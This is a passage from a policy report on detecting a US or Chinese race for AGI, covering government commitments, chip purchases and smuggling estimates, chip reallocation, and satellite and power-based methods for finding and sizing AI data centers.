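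By this standard, most of the statements from Washington and Beijing show little commitment. Essays, study sessions, new names and advisory reports commit a government to almost nothing, and a task force commits it to little more. Genesis and the procurement rules in China's plan show somewhat more commitment, because Genesis sets deadlines for officials and the rules put firms' money at stake, but both support science and self-reliance rather than a race for AGI.

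China's strongest commitments so far concern adoption. The "AI+" policy calls for intelligent devices and agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that Beijing backs its plan to spread AI through industry with incentives and sanctions. The United States has no equivalent. Officials can be penalized for missing a numerical target, but not for failing to "explore" AGI. If Beijing replaced the adoption targets with targets for the capability of a single model, or excused provinces from them to free computing power, that would be strong evidence of a change.

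In the United States the equivalent would be a law or an appropriation. Congress could grant the multiyear contracts that the commission asked for, or the Pentagon could issue a DX rating for AI chips. Companies whose orders were delayed by the rating would soon complain in public. A budget request that named AGI and took the money from an established weapons program would be nearly as strong a sign. Secret funding could avoid the public argument, but officials whose programs lost money would still know about the cuts.

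A policy that requires sacrifice can also be evidence against a race. Brookings reports that Washington relaxed its export controls enough to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and that Beijing responded by limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A leadership that wanted AGI as soon as possible would have had good reason to buy as many chips as it could. If Beijing lifted those limits while its own chipmakers were losing orders, that would be better evidence of a race than anything Xi has said about AI so far.

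## Chip purchases, smuggling and allocation

Any race for AGI would need advanced chips, and buying and shipping them leaves records. Only a few companies make these chips, governments license their export, customs officers log the servers that contain them, and sellers report the revenue to shareholders. An observer can often tell from these records that a country is getting more chips. It is much harder to tell who is using them and for what, and an observer would need to know that to distinguish a race from an ordinary boom in chip purchases.

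### From the factory to the cluster

An AI chip combines parts from different factories. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it running. A packaging plant joins them with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because there are so few factories, inspectors could monitor all production or even halt it.

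Extra orders at these factories are the earliest sign in the chain. A chip takes roughly five months to make from a wafer, and installing it in a working cluster can take weeks or months more. But outsiders lose much of that time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) launched a public database of the logic, memory and packaging that leading chip designers consume. Its figures ran to the end of 2025, but it came out in May 2026, and by then chips started in December were nearly finished.

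Even the company best placed to notice a diversion at this step can miss it. TSMC produced logic dies that ended up in Huawei's chips despite American export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the resulting chips gave China as much computing power as about 1 million H100s.

China's own production is harder to follow. SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei, and CXMT is starting to make HBM. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expect CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Beijing could not easily hide factories on that scale, though it could hide who gets their output. The expansion is weak evidence of a race, because any government cut off from foreign chips would want to make its own. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China was trying to localize nearly every major part of the supply chain in response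 to American controls.

Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the highest-performance chips and has denied it for China by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. The Commerce Department therefore learns who wants to buy chips, but the public usually sees little more than the seller's totals. Under a newer rule, exporters must certify that sales to China won't reduce the supply to American customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, connects the rule to a campaign in Congress to put American buyers first. Because the rule favors American buyers as a group rather than a single developer, it looks more like industrial policy than a sign of a race for AGI.

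Changes to license rules can also quickly change a country's purchases. IFP estimates that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would reduce the American lead in computing power, leaving the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much as China. A surge in Chinese purchases after such a change would reflect a decision in Washington at least as much as one in Beijing.

Customs records cover physical shipments but often don't show where the chips end up. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import around 15 percent of the world's chip production, yet the country records only 3 percent of world chip imports. Many chips arrive inside servers, phones and other finished goods. Analysts can learn more by comparing records from both ends of a trade route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia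 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A sudden rise in trade is more ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were 366 percent higher in March 2025 than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* raises the possibility of smuggling to China, but Malaysia was also attracting data centers, and buyers were hurrying to buy ahead of a new American export rule.

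Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that American law bars from export, so brokers in China advertise them and talk to reporters. CNAS (2025) cites one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The buyer was an electrical appliance company, and the order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation.

Public tenders can also identify state buyers. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. An ordinary research group could use 56 chips, but an attempt at AGI would need far more.

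Company accounts give the broadest view of chip purchases. Analysts divide a seller's revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then use disclosures and press reports to assign them to buyers. The method works well for Nvidia, which reports to shareholders every quarter, and less well for Huawei, which has no public shareholders. Sales may also appear in Nvidia's accounts some time before the final customer can use the chips, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers them to a server assembler.

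### Estimating the smuggled share

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with chips that went missing from legal supply chains. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling.

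The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and bases its middle guess of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

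By this estimate, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The increase is weak evidence of a national effort. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, which gave Chinese firms a new reason to buy on the black market. The known buyers are also scattered. Smuggling would be better evidence of a race if one buyer began to outbid the rest, or if officials stopped dealers from selling to anyone else.

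### What each country has

The table gives estimates in H100-equivalents. They all come from Epoch AI, although the first and third are versions cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Quantity | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| World total, about the end of 2025 | 20.2 million | Leaves out sellers' unsold stock |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14.3 million | Includes chips they rent to others or keep abroad |
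| Chinese companies, legal imports and domestic chips | 1.12 million | Leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Forecast from memory supply and product plans |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | At most about 6 percent of Nvidia's |

The figure for the five American companies comes from Epoch AI's calculation that they hold 71 percent of the world total. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, counting both legal and smuggled chips. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds, and they omit China from a chart of planned clusters because they have too little information.

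Huawei's output depends on memory more than on anything else. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of the total would use slower memory, and the rest would rely on old stockpiles or smuggled HBM. Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes more generous assumptions, including 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, but still estimates that Huawei would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

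These comparisons probably overstate how useful Huawei's chips are for training, because an H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated speed and ignores its software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but returned to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run. For now, the movement of Nvidia chips within China may therefore be a better sign of a large training effort than growth in Huawei's sales.

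### The chips without a known owner

Epoch's tracing is more complete for America than for China. The version of its data cited in mid-2026 traces 15.7 million units to named companies and leaves another 4.5 million untraced. Chinese companies hold 1.12 million of those, and everyone else, including many smaller firms whose names are known, holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but their figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents.

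Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million units unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A state would have to obtain nearly all of those chips to reach it, and most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has surveyed. Some could well be in China already, because Epoch excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total and would have to count them under another owner.

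But a state doesn't need untraced chips to race. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, who may not be the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so two of the leading American developers would barely appear in a list of owners. The label "China" covers both private and state companies, so the ownership figures would not change if Beijing told Alibaba to give half its chips to a government project.

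Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Renting would help a commercial developer, but a secret state project would risk exposure by the foreign provider and could suddenly lose access.

### How much a covert project could gather

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. *Plan A* estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert and hide chips a year before the agreement started, it could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

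Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why the share is so small. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and use the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC to find existing ones. They would then move almost all of these to data centers that the other side could inspect. The project expects the two countries to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

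Nobody currently inspects Huawei's deliveries for the US government, and no agreement requires the United States or China to declare its chips. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with roughly 3 percent of the world's computing power into China. That is twice the top of the project's range, although those chips went to many different buyers.

The same percentages also represent many more chips as the world's stock grows. At the end of 2025, 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the stock would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. One branch of the scenario gives a covert project about 500,000.

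More importantly, a state that has signed no agreement has little reason to use only hidden chips. It can use chips its companies own openly and hide only what the chips are used for. The project calculates that a hidden 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion under the scenario's restrictions, which is too slow to count as racing. The estimate is useful for designing a treaty, and it suggests that even strict monitoring would miss some chips, but it shouldn't be used as an upper limit on what China could put into AGI now.

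### Buying and hoarding

Buying more chips is the easiest of these activities to see and the least informative. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a country that doubled its purchases in a year would be falling behind the market. To treat purchases as a sign of a race, an analyst would have to find that they were well above the trend and rule out a popular new product or a change in export rules as the cause.

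DeepSeek's plans illustrate how large ordinary demand for chips has become. TechNode (2026) reports that the company wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 80,000 H100s, as much computing power as one of Huawei's own large data centers in the same region.

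The priority Huawei gives DeepSeek's order matters more than the order's size. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the order equals half a year's supply. If Huawei filled it at once and made every other customer wait, an observer would have reason to ask who had set the priorities. But Huawei might prefer its most famous customer, and the reported schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

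Hoarding, which means buying chips or parts and storing them for later, is harder to see. Companies rarely publish detailed inventories, and export controls give them an innocent reason to hoard, since any manufacturer that expected to lose its supplier would probably stockpile. Chinese firms collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024. RAND thought in 2025 that the firms had enough for the next few years, but Epoch now expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

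Storing finished chips would be slight evidence against a race already under way, because a government in a hurry would use them immediately. The computing power a dollar buys improves by about 30 percent a year, so money spent on chips that sit in a warehouse for two years could have bought about 1.7 times as much computing power if the buyer had waited. A government might still stockpile chips if it expected a blockade or a war, but the stockpile would then be stronger evidence of that expectation than of a race for AGI.

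### Pooling chips for one user

Reallocation means taking chips from their current users and giving them to one project. It is the best sign for telling whether a state has decided to race, because that decision is defined by sacrificing other uses of the chips. Unlike buying more chips, giving up half of them forces a company to let down some of its customers.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, work through an American case for Epoch AI. They imagine that the government starts a project, consolidates the private sector's chips and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Apollo's share would be about $244 billion a year today. By the end of 2027, they calculate, the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed for 100 days, with low-precision arithmetic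 that doubles an H100's speed, these would perform about

27 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP.

That is around 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

Spending on this scale might not stand out, because Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend about that much, $244 billion a year, on Nvidia's hardware anyway. Adding Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 to the world total gives about 43 million H100-equivalents, and at a 72 percent share the United States would have about 31 million by the end of this year. American companies would then have bought as many chips as the national project was expected to, a year early, even though no such project exists.

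Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating existing chips in one project, without adding any, would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. A calculation that would have taken the leading developer 100 days would then take 20 to 25. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the chips are spread across many sites and Google's work differently from Nvidia's.

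Pooling on that scale would be hard to hide from outsiders. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent chips to thousands of customers, who would lose service or pay more. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the ads and posts people see, so losing chips would reduce their revenue, and they would have to explain the drop to shareholders. A smaller transfer would be much easier to hide, because a government that quietly rented a tenth of one company's chips would look like any other large customer.

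Reallocation is even more worth watching in China, because Beijing cannot buy enough chips for a comparable project. By the same calculation, 2 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a fourteenth of the American figure. That many chips is less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is now the world's largest. A Chinese leadership that wanted the biggest possible training run would have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others that are already short of them.

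It's also harder to see who uses chips in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its computing power without something like a requirement for sellers to check their customers. Epoch AI has begun to estimate use as well as ownership, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much computing power five leading developers devote to research, training and serving users. Even good estimates for those companies would miss a new state project. Observers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as higher cloud prices, tighter limits on popular chatbots and falling cloud revenue at listed companies.

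Each of those signs can have an innocent cause. A developer may move chips from serving users to training its next model for a few months, then move them back. A merger, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI, can put many chips under one owner without any order from the state. China's planned national computing network could move work between data centers to fill idle ones.

An analyst can rule out some of these causes by checking who is giving up chips and who is getting them. Commercial pressure usually moves chips toward paying customers, as in DeepSeek's plan for Inner Mongolia. It rarely makes competitors hand chips to the same rival, and it gives them no reason to continue after that rival has finished training a model. If several Chinese cloud companies cut their customers' capacity in the same quarter, with no new export rule and no delay in Huawei's deliveries, a state order would be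 a likely explanation. But the warning could be short, because the chips would already be installed and running.

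## Data-center construction and electricity supply

A hundred thousand chips need a building, a cooling system and a power line. Construction usually takes more than a year and happens in the open, so it can give earlier warning than a transfer of chips that are already running, which outsiders may not notice. Researchers outside government now track construction with commercial satellite images and public documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which accompanies its database of AI data centers, explains the procedure in detail.

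### From a candidate site to a chip count

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search with company announcements, local news, social media posts and older databases, then turn to images once they have a rough location. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked over Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

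A secret site would not be announced, which would make it much harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without knowing where to look.

Once analysts have a candidate site, they look for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The most important is cooling equipment, which appears as rows of boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. The others are a line of backup generators and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations are usually open gray lots full of metal frames, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out of it.

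Cooling equipment also helps distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. A rack of recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat takes large outdoor equipment. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, two of the three zones visibly had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. But Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to be able to tell the two kinds of data center apart.

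The analysts then estimate power from the cooling equipment. They count the units, measure the fans, and look up the capacity of similar products. Two formulas give the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers can draw. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

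Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how hard the equipment runs. Actual errors have been smaller. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other estimates for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of them. But the team had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so it may be less accurate for undocumented sites, especially if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size.

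The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is a good site to work through. Six estimates of the power needed by one building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, the company building the campus, put the computers' share at 103 MW, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.4. Each Nvidia B200 chip in these servers can draw about 1.2 kilowatts, and the other equipment in the servers and data halls multiplies that by about 1.74. The number of chips is therefore

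103,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000.

A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the low precision Epoch AI uses for comparison, so the building holds roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 H100-equivalents for the first building and about 1.02 million, with 824 MW of power, for all eight. In September 2026 Oracle said six buildings with 618 MW were ready, exactly six times the 103 MW figure for one building. This is better evidence of how much of the campus was finished than of the method's accuracy, because the 103 MW figure came from the builder, not from an image.

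The last step depends heavily on knowing the type of chip. The next table compares Abilene with three Chinese sites, using Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | IT power | Chips, as inferred | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
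| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |

If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with the chips used in Abilene, the same electricity would support about 209,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times the estimate. A mistake about the chips could therefore affect the estimate more than the factor of two in the cooling model. This is a particular problem in China, where a site could contain unrecorded smuggled chips. But a project limited to the Ascend 910C would need about 180 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the cooling for that much power would be hard to miss.

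Analysts compare satellite images from different dates to judge whether a building is running. Satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored smears. Analysts saw these smears above the cooling towers of Horinger's first building in June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above the same towers, but none above the towers of another building, which still had a crane over it. At Zhangbei in December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggests that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it. Parked cars are weaker evidence, since they may only mean that staff are on site.

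These signs show that a building is running but not how hard its chips are working. Thermal images may eventually help measure that. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, fine enough to distinguish a data hall from its substation. SatVu, which sells these images, told DataCentreNews UK that a future fleet could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

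### Checking announcements against the ground

The Federation of American Scientists' study compared satellite images with public claims about two sites. The first was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The opening date also moved from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

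Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but an observer who relied on its press releases would have expected the building more than a year too early. A government that wanted to appear further ahead than it was could mislead people in the same way. Images are a good check on such claims because construction follows a regular order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, walls, then cooling and power equipment. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may also see where the rows of racks will stand.

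The second site was Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst inferred from the size of a third substation there that it could supply about 150 MW, the same figure the local utility had announced. Photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The aerial photographs, permits and utility's statements were as informative as the satellite images. An American studying a Chinese site would have satellite images, but probably not aerial photographs or statements from the utility.

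### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites took, or were expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. The first building opens well before that. The table adds a Google site from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Site | Work begins | First building running | Months |
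|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | May 2024 | September 2025 | 17 |
| Huawei, Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |
| Google, Omaha | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 |

Some of the opening dates rest partly on assumptions. For VNET, Epoch AI added three months for fitting out the interior after the building looked complete. For American sites, it assumes by default that a data center opens 150 days after the roof is on, or later if the cooling and power equipment isn't yet in place. An error of a few months would matter a good deal to someone with only 15 months of warning.

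A state in a hurry could build faster than these times suggest. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days, rather than the two years it had been told to expect, by using an empty appliance factory. Converting an old factory or warehouse avoids clearing, foundation work and roofing, the stages easiest to see from above. The state would still have to add cooling and power, but observers might have only a few months to notice that work. If the state took over data centers already running, there might be no construction to see.

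Some signs appear before construction starts. Developers have to acquire land, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) notes that villages in Horinger had to make way for data centers. In the United States, companies need air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the applications often include the number of generators, their capacity and a plan of the buildings. Grid operators publish forecasts of new demand, and some utilities name the customer. China publishes fewer such documents, but local governments often announce progress. One of them reported in September 2026 that a building at Horinger had passed a completion filing, and VNET held a public signing ceremony with the city of Ulanqab as it began to clear the land.

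The electrical equipment can come even earlier. Abilene had a 200 MW substation in 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first Stargate building. Nobody could have inferred an OpenAI data center from it, since a substation can equally well serve a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Orders for large transformers are similarly ambiguous. In the United States these orders often take more than two years to fill, so they would give plenty of notice, but utilities, wind farms and factories also buy large transformers, and manufacturers rarely name their customers.

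*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, suggests tracking delivery times on orders for the Chinese-made components that American data centers depend on. Longer delivery times might be a sign that China was diverting the components to a project of its own. The idea is appealing because Chinese factories would have to sacrifice foreign income to do this, and because American buyers would notice the delay without any need for spies.

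But transformer deliveries can slow for many reasons. A worldwide construction boom can fill factories' order books, tariffs can disrupt shipping, and Beijing could hold back exports to slow American companies. An analyst could rule out some of these by comparing suppliers. If transformers from South Korea and Germany were just as late as Chinese ones, the boom would be the likely cause. If only Chinese transformers were late, the analyst could check whether ordinary Chinese customers were waiting too. Long waits only for foreign customers would suggest a trade dispute. A race would be much more likely if everyone faced long waits except a few unnamed sites.

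### Where detection weakens

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW rests on a small experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It was tested on data centers whose power capacity was already known. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, relies on this work and reports that the classifier recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

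Four sites are too few to establish much, since a program able to spot half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

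A program that detects every data center may also raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200,000 large buildings and 300 of them are data centers above 10 MW. A program that finds all 300 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 2,300 candidates, and only about one in eight will be real. Someone then has to examine each one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter and other methods to confirm the results.

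Their own analysis follows a facility down through four sizes and asks when it stops looking unusual. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the site | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites, aircraft and power records all work | They work only partly, though hiding the site is difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites and aircraft work, power records partly | All three fail |
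| 1,000 | 1 MW | Satellites fail, aircraft and power records work partly | All three fail |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | All three fail | All three fail |

At 10,000, the facility needs cooling towers but fits into about 2,000 square meters. This is unusual, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At 1,000, air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets replace the towers. At 100, the computers fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

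Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. A data center draws a high, flat load day and night, while most businesses use less after closing time. But many other sites draw 10 MW around the clock, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. An observer would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government is unlikely to get, and a state can avoid the grid by generating its own power.

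An inspector enforcing a strict treaty might have to worry about a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, but that site alone would be of little use to a racing state, because the 100-day training run calculated earlier would take 27 years there.

A state could instead spread its computing power across many small sites. A hundred buildings with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would total 100,000, and satellites would probably find none of them. Training one model across the sites would be slow, but they could more easily run separate experiments or generate training data. Each site would need its own technicians, deliveries and guards, so the best warning would come from defectors, suppliers and careless employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to suppliers' records in particular, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips.

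Building a data center underground hides the halls but not the excavation, and the heat still has to escape. Vibration sensors can detect underground activity, but only from nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. A military base is visible, but it can disguise a data center because guards, fences and a private power supply are normal there. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underwater sites a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised buildings, because hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs and construction would be conspicuous.

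Public databases also miss data centers that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier it covered about 15 percent, so much of what was missing then had simply not been examined yet. Coverage is weakest in China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a map based on the same data, counted three Chinese sites among 86 in September 2026. The absence of a large Chinese data center from public lists is therefore not a sign that anyone concealed it.

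### Unfinished, idle and imagined sites

*China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. The figure comes from a research institute with ties to the Chinese government. It includes announced data centers that may never open, so it doesn't show how many China has. Finished data centers may also get little use.

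American plans also shrink. Crusoe cut a Texas project called Goodnight from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. The Ohio town of Lordstown, where OpenAI has another site, has banned future data centers. Politics in China may instead favor construction. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) describes faster construction there. Chinese companies and officials can therefore probably deliver more of what they announce, but adding up announcements would still overestimate what both countries will build.

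Idle capacity is a particular problem in China because local governments have overbuilt data centers. Finished buildings with few chips would look from above like a rapid national mobilization. Epoch AI allows for this in its estimate for Horinger's next building by multiplying the planned capacity by about 76 percent, the share of racks reportedly in use in the area. Motionless fans and snow on the chillers can reveal that a building is idle, but only if someone buys an image taken on the right day.

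In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that a military complex in southwest Beijing could be hiding a secret AGI program. The complex, which the Financial Times had reported on, covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that it has room for a huge data center, that its military purpose would justify the secrecy, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. But his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and he says the complex probably serves as a hardened command center.

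This argument addresses only whether a data center could be there. A command center would have the same area, guards and tunnels, so seeing them hardly changes the odds that the site is a data center. Webster adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it also means that finding nothing is only weak evidence against the idea. Signs of something a command center doesn't need would be more informative. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would require at least 100 MW, and probably closer to 200 MW with Huawei's chips. New transmission lines able to carry that much power, or an unexplained source of heat that stayed constant day and night, would give the conjecture some support.

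### Whose computers, and for what

Even an accurate estimate of a data center's capacity doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the user of the VNET campus in Ulanqab, but marks this as speculative. Cloud companies rent out their data centers under contracts that are often secret, and a change of tenant, even to a state laboratory, isn't visible from above.

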